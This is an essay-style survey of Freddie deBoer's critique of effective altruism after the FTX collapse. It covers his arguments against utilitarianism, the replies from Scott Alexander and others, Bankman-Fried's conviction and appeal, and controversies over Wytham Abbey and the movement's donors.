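# Freddie deBoer's criticism of effective altruism after the FTX collapse

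## DeBoer, effective altruism and the fall of FTX

Freddie deBoer is an American essayist and self-described Marxist who has criticised effective altruism since 2022. Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement and research field that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. In November 2022 it lost one of its largest donors when FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange founded by Sam Bankman-Fried, went bankrupt amid what a jury later found to be fraud. A year after the bankruptcy, deBoer's *The Effective Altruism Shell Game 2.0* argued that effective altruism has good features but none that are particular to it. Two bloggers who defend the movement wrote long replies: Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra DeBoer On Movement Shell Games*, and the pseudonymous Bentham's Bulldog (2023), in *Freddie DeBoer Is Wrong About Effective Altruism*.

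DeBoer comes to the subject from education and left-wing politics. He earned a doctorate in English at Purdue University in 2015, with a dissertation on a standardised test of college learning, and has taught in high schools and colleges. In his first book, *The Cult of Smart* (2020), he argues that no school reform can succeed while people treat academic ability as the measure of human worth. His second, *How Elites Ate the Social Justice Movement* (2023), is about why the racial justice movement that followed the killing of George Floyd produced so little policy. His website also lists a novel, *The Mind Reels* (2025), and *All in Your Head*, a critique of mental health culture that Simon & Schuster scheduled for October 2026.

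DeBoer is an old-school Marxist, though a weary one. He wrote in *Effective Altruism Has a Novelty Problem* that Marx's theory of history describes the world better than any other philosophy he has encountered, but he has spent his adult life running into its limits. He dates the start of his political life to the day he left orthodox Marxist reading groups. He says real organising means renting the portable toilets for a demonstration, and he sees people who have energy only for the riot as tourists. He is similarly impatient with effective altruism.

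### What effective altruists do

DeBoer quotes the Centre for Effective Altruism's definition of effective altruism before attacking it. The Centre, a charity that runs the movement's main conferences and online forum, describes effective altruism as partly research into which problems matter most and how best to solve them, and partly a community of people who try to act on the results. It bases its case on the claim that some charities help 100 or even 1,000 times as many people as others for the same money. If that is right, the choice of charity can matter far more than the size of the gift, since $100 given to a charity that is a hundred times better does as much good as $10,000 given to the other.

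Charity evaluation follows from that claim. GiveWell, an American organisation, studies the evidence on charities and recommends those it judges to do the most good per dollar. A commenter on deBoer's 2022 post said GiveWell directs about $500 million a year, mostly to deworming, malaria nets and cash grants to poor people in Africa. Such choices are based mostly on prices. American Dreaming's *Freddie deBoer Is Wrong About Effective Altruism* gives the example that the money that buys one hungry man a meal in Milwaukee might feed a family in rural Africa for a week.

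Two Oxford organisations applied the same thinking to donors themselves. According to Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* (2023), Giving What We Can started in 2009 to help people find the most effective charities and commit a substantial part of their income to them. Its pledge is 10% of income. 80,000 Hours, named after the length of an average working life, followed two years later and studies which careers do the most good.

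One early answer to the career question was earning to give, which means choosing a well-paid career in order to donate much of the income. A banker who gives away half of a large salary may be able to pay for several aid workers, and so may do more good than by becoming one. *Effective Altruism* (2024), a Pomona College course page, gives as its chief example Matt Wage, who took a job in finance so that he could give large sums to charity. But the job itself may do harm, and American Dreaming, a newsletter friendly to the movement, concedes that an executive at a predatory lender might cancel out the good that the donations do. The newsletter made this concession at the time of deBoer's first round of posts, before anyone outside FTX knew how well it applied to that company.

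The habit of counting also led part of the movement away from malaria and towards longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists worry most about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, and they focus largely on engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence that escapes human control. The argument for this shift is arithmetical. Cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million would save, on average, about 8,000 of the roughly 8 billion people now alive, and the figure becomes enormous once future generations are included. It is harder to know whether a given project cuts the chance by that much. Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, says that the sums favour work on such risks under many assumptions, but that someone who makes different assumptions can avoid the conclusion.

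By the autumn of 2022 longtermism had reached electoral politics. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022), published less than four weeks before FTX failed, called it a growing strain of effective altruism, popular among an elite in technology and politics. The article describes Carrick Flynn's campaign for Congress in Oregon that year, which focused on economic growth and preparation for pandemics and other disasters. Many Oregonians found this far-fetched, even though a pandemic was under way. The expensive television advertising and the suspicion of cryptocurrency money behind it did not help, and Flynn lost the Democratic primary.

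None of this displaced global health. Bentham's Bulldog, a defender of the movement, estimates that about half of its money goes to global health and around a third to longtermist causes. These figures are rough, but they matter because a good part of deBoer's complaint is about what effective altruists talk about, and a cause's share of the discussion can differ widely from its share of the spending.

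### Bankman-Fried and the collapse

Bankman-Fried was the most famous person ever to earn to give. As a physics student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he met William MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who did most to found the movement, and MacAskill suggested the idea to him. He became a trader at the firm Jane Street, then founded his own trading firm, Alameda Research, in 2017 and FTX in 2019. Bentham's Bulldog does not dispute that Bankman-Fried first set out to make a fortune in order to give it away, or that people held him up as a major figure in the movement. He funded longtermist projects through a foundation called the Future Fund, which gave $36.5 million to Effective Ventures, a charity that MacAskill chaired. He also financed the political committee behind Flynn's advertisements.

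At its height, FTX was the world's second-largest cryptocurrency exchange. It advertised during the Super Bowl, the quarterback Tom Brady and the comedian Larry David endorsed it, and Bankman-Fried testified before Congress. In early November 2022, customers tried to withdraw their deposits faster than FTX could pay them, and on 11 November it filed for bankruptcy. Neumeister reports in *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (2026) that the court found Bankman-Fried had publicly reassured customers while spending their funds on real estate, political contributions and investments, and had falsified business records to conceal the transfers. Customers lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion.

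A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy on 2 November 2023. On 28 March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Kaplan said Bankman-Fried had repeatedly committed perjury on the witness stand, and refused to give him credit for the chance that some customers and investors might get money back.

Bankman-Fried's lawyers argued on appeal that the judge had unfairly limited the evidence he could present. On 12 June 2026 a three-judge panel of the federal appeals court in Manhattan rejected this argument and called the government's evidence "robust". The panel also upheld an $11 billion forfeiture order, according to Law360's *2nd Circ. Backs Bankman-Fried's 25-Year Fraud Conviction*, and found his claim that he could have repaid customers in full irrelevant. ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026) noted that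 he had applied for a presidential pardon that same week. The conviction still stood in August, when ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026) reported a denial by the appeals court in New York.

### What deBoer wrote, and when

DeBoer's posts fall on both sides of the collapse, and his main statement since then came a full year after it.

- August 2022: "Effective Altruism Has a Novelty Problem". Jack Cunningham linked to it on the Effective Altruism Forum on 10 August, a few hours before tcelferact (2022), in *Why say ‘longtermism’ and not just ‘extinction risk’?*, took up the movement's vocabulary on the same site. The movement was then enjoying a burst of publicity. Within the same two days forum members shared a *Time* cover story about it and a *New Yorker* profile of MacAskill, whose book *What We Owe the Future* was about to appear.
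- August or September 2022: "My Brief Brief Against Utilitarianism". Utilitarianism is the moral theory that the right act is the one producing the greatest total well-being. American Dreaming, answering both posts together, explains that deBoer wrote this one after readers objected to the first.
- November 2023: "The Effective Altruism Shell Game 2.0". DeBoer introduces it as an update of an earlier post, redone from scratch. He calls Bankman-Fried "recently-convicted", so he finished it after 2 November, and an audio version of Alexander's reply went out on the SSC Podcast (2023) on 4 December.
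- Truthdig, a left-wing news site, co-published the essay under a harsher title, as deBoer's *The Effective Altruism Scam 2.0*. The argument is the same almost to the word.

Bentham's Bulldog replied to the "Shell Game" essay on 23 December 2023, using the same title as American Dreaming's earlier reply to the 2022 posts. Only the later reply deals with FTX. DeBoer explains his doubts about AI risk at more length in other posts.

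DeBoer's tone hardened between the two years. In August 2022 he said he was "more sympathetic than critical" towards both effective altruists and the rationalists, an overlapping internet community devoted to better reasoning. He said that EA people had taught him a great deal about the failings of the nonprofit world, and he expected the movement to mature once its members stopped treating it as a way to be special. He was offering advice, though rudely. He called the movement's more provocative ideas insane, citing as his main example a proposal to wipe out predatory animals, and American Dreaming got the impression that he found the whole movement obnoxious and immature.

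By November 2023 deBoer had stopped hoping the movement would improve and wanted its label dropped. He described effective altruism as "functionally a branding exercise" and asked Alexander and the journalist Matt Yglesias, who had both complained of an excessive backlash, why they did not keep the charitable work they liked and throw out the rest. In a comment beneath the essay, evidently his own, he went further and told supporters to "just break up with" effective altruism as an entity and to argue for efficiency inside existing charities. He still praised people doing good work under the movement's name, but he objected to the name and the culture around it.

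The fall of FTX probably explains part of the change. By deBoer's account, the movement went from media darling to an object of widespread suspicion within about a year. He mentions Dylan Matthews, a Vox journalist whose enthusiasm he had teased in 2022, and who published a piece expressing regrets four months after endorsing the movement. But deBoer also writes that nobody needs Bankman-Fried's dealings to question effective altruism, and he had criticized it himself before FTX collapsed. In August 2022 he complained that the movement's sound ideas were commonplace and its distinctive ones bad, and that its social life rewarded showy novelty. His claim that the movement's way of recruiting people is bound to produce self-dealing grifters appears in the 2023 essay, which he wrote after Bankman-Fried was convicted.

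## DeBoer's case against the movement's aims and its utilitarian reasoning

Most of deBoer's argument in his November 2023 essay does not depend on Bankman-Fried or the collapse of FTX. He mainly objects that the movement adds nothing good to ordinary charity. He also thinks it uses that charity as cover for promoting utilitarianism, which he considers a discredited theory.

### The shell-game argument

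A shell game is a street swindle in which the pea is never under the cup the player picks. As deBoer tells it, supporters describe effective altruism as an aim nobody could oppose, and anyone who then looks for the substance finds a collection of strange opinions. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The movement's stated aim is to do good effectively, and everyone who sincerely gives to charity shares that aim.
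2. The positions that set effective altruists apart are dubious.
3. People outside the movement also recommend the good work its members do, such as preventing malaria and providing clean water.
4. So donors can keep the good work and drop the framework.

DeBoer compares effective altruism's stated aim of doing good well to a political platform of "do politics good". He says public ownership of industry is a real political philosophy because a person can reject it, whereas nobody can reject doing good well. His examples of the movement's dubious positions include hoarding money for interstellar colonisation rather than feeding the poor, debates about how sentient termites are, and longtermism with its fixation on AI. Defenders complain that he picks the silliest ideas he can find, and he answers that the movement's culture rewards such ideas.

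One of deBoer's own examples is neither banal nor absurd. He recalls effective altruists who wanted to defund public libraries to buy mosquito nets, and says that one could at least have a meaningful argument about values with them. That makes their view a debatable position about where money should go, though most donors reject it in practice. American Dreaming had made a similar point against the 2022 posts, calling it "radically counterintuitive" that a stranger 5,000 miles away could benefit more from a $50 cheque than the local children's hospital.

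Alexander's reply on Astral Codex Ten begins with a definition he admits he is making up on the spot. By this definition, effective altruists give a fixed and considered share of their income, traditionally 10%, or take a job in a charitable field. They compare charities as seriously as a hedge fund investor compares stocks, preferably with some rough arithmetic. And they actually do these things, instead of writing essays that call them obvious. Alexander guesses that less than a tenth of people give on that scale, less than a tenth of those compare charities seriously, and less than a tenth of people who endorse both ideas follow through, which multiplies to under one person in 1,000. He has no survey to support these guesses, but he adds that when people tell him they hate the focus on AI instead of mosquito nets, he asks whether they donate to mosquito nets, and they almost never do.

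This undermines deBoer's inference that a movement with a commonplace aim must be redundant, but not his claim about the aim itself, since nearly everyone may want to do good effectively even if hardly anyone does the calculations. A reader made the same point in a comment on deBoer's essay by comparing effective altruism to medicine, where it also sounds obvious that evidence should decide what works, but the practice is also less common than one would expect.

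Alexander explains what a movement might add by comparing it with Alcoholics Anonymous. Many alcoholics want to quit in principle, but only some join a group that makes quitting easier. His main evidence is his own experience. He doubts he would give much if he had not taken the Giving What We Can pledge. Every year he means to research obscure charities, remembers on 27 December that he hasn't, and gives to whichever one GiveWell ranks first. He grants that religions and political groups have their own ways of holding people to their good intentions. In his account, the pledge works as a commitment and doesn't require donors to hold any view about termites.

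He also calls it tautological that if you remove the parts of a movement everyone accepts, many people will hate what is left. DeBoer's own socialism would fare no better under this test. Nearly everyone wants workers to live decently, and without that aim, socialism is left with public ownership of industry, which many people oppose. So the bare fact that the remainder is controversial tells us little. DeBoer has to show that each of effective altruism's distinctive positions is wrong, but in this essay he mostly lists them and trusts the reader to find them ridiculous.

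DeBoer advises people to promote efficiency and evidence within existing charities and forget the label. Alexander answers that the movement consists of organisations with plain purposes, such as GiveWell and 80,000 Hours, and that general support for charity doesn't make any of them unnecessary. He says they could all exist without a common name, but they share staff and conferences, so people would soon want a word for them. He also reminds deBoer of an earlier essay in which deBoer scolded social justice activists for refusing to accept any name for their politics.

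Sam Atis, a blogger whom deBoer cites approvingly against utilitarianism, has a better objection to deBoer's advice. Bentham's Bulldog quotes him as saying that it is already weird to give a tenth of one's income to malaria charities or a kidney to a stranger, and that people weird enough to do so will also take wild animals and future generations seriously. Perhaps the good work and the odd ideas do have the same source, but Alexander himself mentions Bill Gates, who follows the philosophy and avoids the social scene. One very rich man does not settle the matter, but his example shows that large-scale, evidence-based giving is possible without the community, and to that extent deBoer's advice holds. It would fail if most ordinary donors needed the community to keep giving, and neither side offers evidence on that beyond personal experience.

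### A Trojan horse for utilitarianism

Under Alexander's definition, donors should use "something like consequentialist reasoning". Consequentialist theories, including utilitarianism, judge acts by their results. So deBoer has some basis for saying that EA most often works as a "Trojan horse for utilitarianism", in which people who come to support charities such as those supplying mosquito nets end up adopting a moral theory. He offers three cases to show that utilitarianism is a bad theory.

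- A parent has bread enough for one starving child of his own or for two starving strangers. A utilitarian must feed the strangers, which offends our sense of personal commitment.
- A janitor rapes a woman in a vegetative state. She feels nothing and he would suffer in prison, so it would be wrong to turn him in. DeBoer thinks this ignores her right to her own body, which she keeps while unconscious.
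- A witness can stop a destructive riot by lying in court against an innocent man. If the riot would do more harm than the conviction, the witness has a duty to lie, whatever justice demands.

He expects utilitarians to respond with rule utilitarianism, which tells people to follow the rules that would produce the most well-being if everyone adopted them. Those rules would presumably include one against perjury. DeBoer thinks this response gives up the simplicity and flexibility that made the theory attractive.

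American Dreaming, answering an earlier version of the hospital case, says a utilitarian could condemn the rape because a community that knew it tolerated such abuse would be worse off. That works only if people find out, and deBoer can stipulate that they don't. The newsletter relies more on the reply that every moral system breaks down somewhere if pushed far enough, so utilitarianism's critics should "show me that it's wrong more often than its alternatives". DeBoer doesn't try to do this, but the demand is fair, since the alternatives have failures too. A strict ban on lying, for instance, would forbid misleading a murderer about where his victim is hiding. But with this reply the newsletter also concedes deBoer's main point, since a theory that gives the wrong answer about perjury and rape cannot be the whole truth about morality.

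Bentham's Bulldog says effective altruists need to accept only beneficentrism, not all of utilitarianism. Beneficentrism is the view that helping others is important and that helping more is better than helping less. A beneficentrist can feed his own child first, report the janitor and tell the truth in court, and still give a tenth of his salary to a malaria charity. Bentham's Bulldog adds that calling effective altruism a Trojan horse for utilitarianism is like calling soup kitchens a Trojan horse for socialism.

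Before FTX collapsed, the writer Erik Hoel argued that this kind of moderation does not work. In *Why I am not an effective altruist*, he wrote that effective altruists must either "swallow" the repugnant results of utilitarianism or "dilute" it into statements almost nobody disputes. Beneficentrism looks like dilution, which revives deBoer's complaint that the movement's aim is banal. But a diluted principle can still be demanding. Few people deny that saving two lives is better than saving one, but most don't choose their charities on that basis.

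McLaughlin raises a more technical worry, that the principle may not stay diluted, in *The train to crazy town*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum that draws on a 1996 paper by the economist Tyler Cowen. Suppose option A is better than option B in every respect except the amount of well-being, and well-being is repeatedly added to B. If a theory can rank any two options, either B eventually overtakes A, so that enough well-being outweighs rights, family and everything else, or each addition counts for less and less until further gains hardly matter. Effective altruists dislike the second result because they began from the view that numbers matter. McLaughlin proposes accepting that some goods have no common scale and using judgement where calculation can't settle the choice, which he thinks is all the movement needs.

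That problem doesn't arise for a donor choosing between an opera house and malaria nets. Longtermists come much closer to it because they count enormous future populations, and deBoer's Trojan horse charge fits them better than it fits GiveWell.

DeBoer also raises what he calls the denominator problem. He argues that people cannot agree on the most effective means while they disagree about ends, and that moral philosophers have never settled what the most good for the most people would be. He is right about some comparisons. A donor cannot calculate how many caged hens equal one child, or whether money for the arts is wasted, which deBoer firmly denies. But donors can compare two malaria charities by deaths prevented per dollar, and a Marxist, a Catholic and a utilitarian can all use the result.

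### The problem of unknowable consequences

DeBoer says that even if everyone agreed on what counts as good, utilitarianism would still fail, because nobody can predict which actions will do the most good. He quotes at length from the philosopher James Lenman, who argues in IAI's *How effective altruism lost the plot* that the universe is too big, and the effects of our actions too far-reaching, for us to have any idea which act is best in the very long run. Lenman calls utilitarianism "a fast track to nihilism" because if only total consequences matter and we know nothing about them, any choice makes as much sense as any other.

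The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves shows in *Cluelessness* that even a small act can raise this problem. A man stops on his way home to help an old lady across the road. This slightly changes the timing of the rest of their journeys, and they delay or hurry other people in turn. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a difference of seconds almost certainly changes which child they conceive. Everything that child and its descendants do then follows partly from the man's decision to stop. These effects are far larger than the benefit to the old lady.

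Greaves shows that the good and bad effects don't cancel out. If each effect is equally likely to be good or bad and all are the same size, the net total tends to grow with the square root of their number, so 100 effects leave a typical imbalance of about 8, and 10,000 leave one of about 80. Lenman is therefore right that we can hardly ever be confident which act will turn out better.

Greaves answers that we don't need to know how things will turn out. We only need each act's expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Helping the old lady might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so might walking past her, and we have no more reason to believe one than the other. If we give the two possibilities equal probability, they cancel out when we compare the acts, and the benefit we can foresee determines which act has the higher expected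 value.

This depends on a principle of indifference, the rule of treating possibilities as equally likely when the evidence favours none of them. Lenman rejects the principle, and it does produce contradictions if used carelessly. For example, a book drawn from an unknown shelf will be either red or not red, which suggests that the probability of red is one half. But counting red as one of ten possible colours suggests a tenth. Greaves thinks this problem matters much less where the possibilities mirror each other, as they do at the roadside.

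Greaves also concedes that in what she calls complex cases, we have real reasons pointing in both directions, and indifference does not help. Malaria nets are a plausible example, because saving children may change population growth, incomes and politics for generations, and there are arguments on both sides about whether each change would be good. She says this form of the problem is especially pressing for effective altruism. Yim, in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019), thinks her view is still too generous to the utilitarian, because the distinction between simple and complex cases fails.

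The dispute continues in *Should We Maximize Utility?* (Lenman and Bramble 2025), where Lenman again charges utilitarians with ignoring the limits of what people can know. Bramble replies with a version of utilitarianism about what we have most reason to do, and explains right action by what would motivate virtuous people.

However, the argument may also count against causes deBoer supports. As Greaves points out, any plausible moral theory gives some weight to consequences, so the problem reaches well beyond utilitarians. DeBoer wants people to keep preventing malaria and supplying clean water, but if our ignorance of the distant future is a reason to ignore GiveWell's estimates, it is also a reason to doubt that those projects do good.

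### The repeated gamble

DeBoer's last argument against utilitarianism, which he takes from Atis and states in one sentence, is that a policy of increasing net utility leads us to accept risks that eventually destroy all utility. McLaughlin's post on *The train to crazy town* gives Atis's version, which Atis credits to the philosopher Thomas Hurka. Atis asks whether you should press a button, and then press it again, if each press has a 51% chance of creating a new world and doubling all the value there is, and a 49% chance of destroying everything.

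If the present value of the world is 1, one press has an expected value of 0.51 × 2 + 0.49 × 0 = 1.02. This is more than 1, so someone who maximises expected value presses. If the world survives, the same calculation applies to the doubled value, so they press again.

| Presses | Chance that anything is left | Value if it is | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 26% | 4 | 1.04 |
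| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 20 | 0.00014% | 1,048,576 | 1.49 |

After ten presses, the expected value has risen by 22%, and the chance that anything remains is about one in 840. All of the gain comes from the unlikely case in which something survives. Someone who follows the rule never stops pressing, and so eventually destroys everything with probability 1.

Maximising expected value is much easier to defend when no single loss rules out further bets. Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that, over a long series of decisions, all but the most risk-averse people would prefer to choose the option with the highest expected value every time. If someone split $1 million into 10,000 separate $100 bets at the same 51% odds, the expected profit would be $20,000 and the chance of coming out ahead would be about 98%. Most charitable grants are more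 like these bets than like the button. The button is therefore an objection to maximising expected value in every possible choice, including choices that risk everything, but only a very weak one to using expected value to compare two health charities.

Bankman-Fried did defend the bet, with caveats, though he never quite said he would press the button. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)* (2022), recorded ten months before FTX failed, he agreed that he was a fairly pure Benthamite utilitarian and said he felt "very strongly" that such a person should be neutral about risks to social welfare. Cowen, the host, then offered him the 51/49 game with the Earth as the stake. Bankman-Fried wanted to assume that the two Earths would not interact, since humans might have colonised the other one anyway, and he wondered how anyone could know the odds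 were real. With those doubts set aside, he accepted the hypothetical. When Cowen objected that repeated play would end in nonexistence, Bankman-Fried defended it, answering "Well, not necessarily" and saying it might end in "an enormously valuable existence".

DeBoer does not mention this interview in the essay or connect the gamble to FTX, but others have made that connection. In another post, *The train to crazy town*, Richard Yetter Chappell (2026) describes a "prominent longtermist" who endorsed double-or-nothing bets on existence, then gambled with customers' deposits and ended up in federal prison. The link is somewhat plausible, because Bankman-Fried reasoned about money in a similar way. A second $10 billion adds little to a rich man's comfort but buys nearly as many mosquito nets as the first, so an altruist should take bigger risks than a selfish investor. When Bankman-Fried made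 this case on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the host agreed. On 17 November 2022, six days after the bankruptcy, 80,000 Hours added a note saying it no longer endorsed him as a positive example.

But the argument about mosquito nets concerns a donor's own fortune. The $8 billion that FTX's customers lost was their money. An honest calculation of expected value would have counted their losses and the damage to every cause Bankman-Fried supported. *Flipping out the cosmic coinflip thought experiment is bad*, a post on the rationalist site LessWrong, attributes his failure to recklessness and blindness to real consequences, and objects to blaming it on taking expected value seriously.

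Chappell thinks such gambles can be discussed in philosophy seminars but shouldn't be acted on. He argues that people who calculate that theft or violence would serve the greater good are usually mistaken, often because they want that answer, so they should distrust the calculation and follow ordinary moral rules. He doesn't think abandoning consequentialism would help, since most philosophers who believe in fixed duties also allow exceptions when the stakes are high enough. DeBoer would probably see this as the same evasion he objects to in rule utilitarians. Chappell's approach does forbid what Bankman-Fried did, but it does so by telling people not to act on the theory's calculations when the results look most dramatic.

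## What deBoer says the FTX affair shows about money, fame and culture

DeBoer blames the social life of effective altruism for Bankman-Fried, where other critics blame the philosophy behind his repeated gamble. He thinks the movement rewards people for being striking, which makes it easy for a self-promoter to get in.

### From novelty to grift

DeBoer made the first half of the argument in August 2022, three months before FTX failed. Within ten minutes of first searching for "effective altruism" online, he was reading a case for killing off every predatory species because predators kill herbivores. He had also noticed that people in the movement like to tell how they looked into it and soon found themselves reading about whether insects have feelings. They think this reflects well on the movement, but deBoer takes it as a sign of immaturity because, in his view, adults are busy arguing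 about taxes, redistribution and individual rights. He compares effective altruists to a man at a party who delivers a showy opinion about a film and then watches to see how impressed you are. He says nutty ideas are inevitable where people earn respect that way, and he doubts that most members would still make the movement their identity if it stopped making them feel special.

DeBoer made the second half of the argument after Bankman-Fried's conviction. He wrote that the movement had by then produced celebrities, at least by its own standards, and that many people seemed to join because they wanted to become one. He argues that the qualities that make someone a celebrity in the movement are almost the opposite of those needed for the boring work of helping people, so that work loses standing. He pictures Bankman-Fried on a Caribbean island among admirers and philosophers, telling everyone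 he is saving the world, and remarks that mundane policy recommendations are unlikely to get anyone there. He concedes that grifters can hijack any movement, but says effective altruism's "basic recruiting strategy is tailor-made for producing them".

DeBoer's criticism doesn't depend on Bankman-Fried having believed in effective altruist ideas. It implies that the movement would still attract people like him if it renounced risky bets but went on admiring the same sort of person. This differs from the claim that the ideas themselves caused the fraud, which holds that Bankman-Fried stole because he took expected value too seriously and that better philosophy might have stopped him.

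DeBoer's argument is weak where it links vanity to theft. Many actors and professors want to be admired, and few of them embezzle. He gives no evidence that fame-seekers in the movement are more dishonest than other members, and he names no grifter besides Bankman-Fried.

DeBoer has better support for the claim that the movement recruited through provocation. Torres (2022), in *Selling "longtermism"*, quotes MacAskill admitting that 80,000 Hours at first promoted earning to give heavily "as a marketing strategy", partly because the media loved such a controversial idea. MacAskill later thought this might have been a mistake. But Torres, a hostile critic, mostly accuses the movement of hiding its strangeness. For example, one researcher's advice on growth was to conform to social norms and avoid needless controversy. MacAskill's book also says little about the vast populations of digital people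 that some longtermists hope for. He said he had run out of space, but Torres suspects he thought the subject would put readers off. DeBoer may be describing how members talk to each other rather than how the movement presents itself to recruits.

Bankman-Fried's history doesn't fit the account well. He was defending utilitarianism in blog posts around 2012, before he met MacAskill. Effective altruism offered hardly any fame then, so a young man seeking it would probably have looked elsewhere. In 2013 the Centre for Effective Altruism worked from a poorly lit basement room in an estate agent's office. An early donor who visited asked, "Is this legal?" About a dozen people worked there and ate budget baguettes and plain hummus every day.

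Bankman-Fried's sincerity is harder to judge. After the collapse, the Vox reporter Kelsey Piper asked him whether his talk of ethics had been mostly a front. He said yes, then added that this wasn't all of it, "but it's a lot". That sounds like the grifter deBoer describes, though a disgraced man has reasons to present himself as cynical. The finance writer Byrne Hobart offers a rival explanation in *Byrne Hobart and Dwarkesh Patel on hardcore believers*, a podcast extract on the EA Forum. He argues that many belief systems have a way of keeping their most zealous members from doing much damage, as when Christians make them monks, and that effective altruism lacks one. On this view, Bankman-Fried was a true believer whom the movement could not restrain. DeBoer and Hobart can't both be right about his motives, but either would expect trouble once such a man had billions of dollars and a devoted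 audience.

### The castle and the book

DeBoer's first piece of evidence about money is that "these people bought a castle", which he reads as a sign that they see themselves as world-historical figures. The castle is Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford built in 1480. MacAskill's charity, Effective Ventures, bought it in April 2022 for just under £15 million, to use for workshops and conferences. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker through which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna give most of their money, provided £17.3 million to buy, renovate and run the house. None of the money came from FTX, according to a statement quoted in *Why did CEA buy Wytham Abbey?*, a thread on the EA Forum.

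The Open Philanthropy officer who investigated the grant explained it in the same thread. Her team had surveyed about 200 people involved or interested in longtermist work, and many said that meeting others at events had strongly influenced them. She said owning a venue would save rent and make more events possible. Because Effective Ventures could resell the house, her team put the real cost in the low millions. She regretted not having thought more about how the purchase would reflect on the wider movement. She also sat on the board of the charity that received the money, and a commenter with 12 years' experience in nonprofits was "astounded" that she had assessed the grant. Another commenter replied that she was on the board as the funder's representative and gained nothing personally.

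In 2024 Open Philanthropy asked for Wytham Abbey to be sold. In a comment on the *Announcement on the future of Wytham Abbey*, the staff member who led its review wrote that the house cost more to run than its events were worth to the funder, but that it would have comfortably met the funder's standards before November 2022. Bad publicity was among his ten main considerations but not among the top three. Alexander Berger, who was co-chief executive when Open Philanthropy made the grant, regretted not objecting at the time. He had not foreseen how easily the house would become a symbol of "EA hypocrisy and self-servingness".

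The sale went through on 11 November 2025. Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026) gives the price as £5.95 million. In *Guy Raveh's Quick takes*, Raveh pointed out the loss of about £9 million, excluding upkeep, to forum members who had once defended the house as an investment. Effective Ventures blamed the market for country estates and said it did not want to keep the house and speculate. Some commenters thought it had sold in a hurry to escape the embarrassment, but another noted that the house had been on the market for 18 months.

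So deBoer was right that the purchase was a mistake, or at least an expensive one, but probably wrong about the reason. Berger attributes the purchase to FTX's promises of huge sums to the same causes, which made money look plentiful and lowered Open Philanthropy's bar for funding. Bankman-Fried's fortune paid for none of the house, but it made the purchase easier to approve. That suggests the cause was careless spending in a boom more than anyone's self-image.

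DeBoer's second example is "EA guru Will MacAskill spending $10 million on promotion for his book", which he counts as part of a constant drip of misappropriated money. The figure seems to come from *What "longtermism" gets wrong about climate change* (Torres, 2022), published eleven days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. In a later article, Torres cited an unnamed person with direct knowledge, who said that MacAskill's team had "floated" $10 million as a ceiling for the total promotional budget and had paid one publicity firm $12,000 a month. At that rate, six months of the firm's work would cost $72,000. The campaign also involved advertisements around London and a good deal of travel, and one guess on the EA Forum, based on gossip, put the total between $1.5 million and $10 million. Someone from the book's side complained beneath Torres's first article about its claim that five experts thanked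 in the book had never been consulted, but did not mention the budget. MacAskill's silence makes a large campaign more plausible but does not confirm the $10 million figure.

DeBoer thus treated a reported maximum as the amount spent. "Misappropriation" is also the wrong word for both examples, because it means using funds without the owner's permission. Open Philanthropy agreed to the house, and nobody has suggested that whoever paid for the book campaign was deceived. FTX did misappropriate its customers' money, and deBoer's choice of word makes a wasteful grant sound like the same sort of act.

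### The donors

Although deBoer is a Marxist, he hardly asks who funds effective altruism and what they get for it. Timothy Noah takes up that question in The New Republic's *Sam Bankman-Fried and the Moral Emptiness of Effective Altruism*, written within days of the bankruptcy. Noah says the movement's most distinctive trait is how deftly it "tiptoes past targets likely to offend billionaires". He found five posts on economic inequality and 205 on wild animal welfare on the movement's forum, and noted that Bankman-Fried had spoken against a tax on billionaires. Táíwò and Stein, in *Is the effective altruism movement in trouble?*, similarly warned that the movement could become a playground for wealthy donors.

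Noah's figures show that the movement depended on very few large donors. Bankman-Fried had pledged $160 million through the Future Fund and Moskovitz had given more than $440 million, so Bankman-Fried accounted for just over a quarter of their combined total. Without him, the movement depended even more on one couple, Tuna and Moskovitz. In *William MacAskill's Shortform*, MacAskill calls it "incredibly lucky" that they came along early. He writes that he has approached many other rich people over the years and that almost none of those conversations led anywhere, even with people who said they were very excited to give. Because billionaire donors are so hard to find, the movement has a strong motive not to look too closely at the ones it has.

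The dependence was still visible in 2026. Open Philanthropy, by then renamed Coefficient Giving, had closed Wytham Abbey by withdrawing its support. Civil Society reports that Effective Ventures' income fell from £31.7 million to £12.1 million in the year to June 2025, although the charity was also turning its projects into independent organisations. The number of small donors is growing. According to Shortform's *EA, AI, and the End of Work* (2026), a summary of a podcast interview, MacAskill said the number of people taking the 10% pledge was growing by 20–30% a year. About 1,200 of them signed up after the podcaster Sam Harris endorsed it, and they have moved over $30 million to effective charities, around a fifteenth of what Moskovitz alone had given by 2022.

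### Replies from the balance sheet

Defenders of the movement answer deBoer mainly by pointing to where the money goes. A commenter on his 2022 post, who put GiveWell's annual total at about $500 million, guessed that people had spent less than $500,000 in all of history discussing the eradication of predators, and nothing attempting it. By those estimates, GiveWell grants at least about 1,000 times as much in one year as has ever been spent on the predator debate. The commenter said people don't talk about the boring things because they are boring. Another reader reported giving through GiveWell after about two hours' thought a year. That reader had no interest in the subculture, so deBoer would be unlikely to meet them socially.

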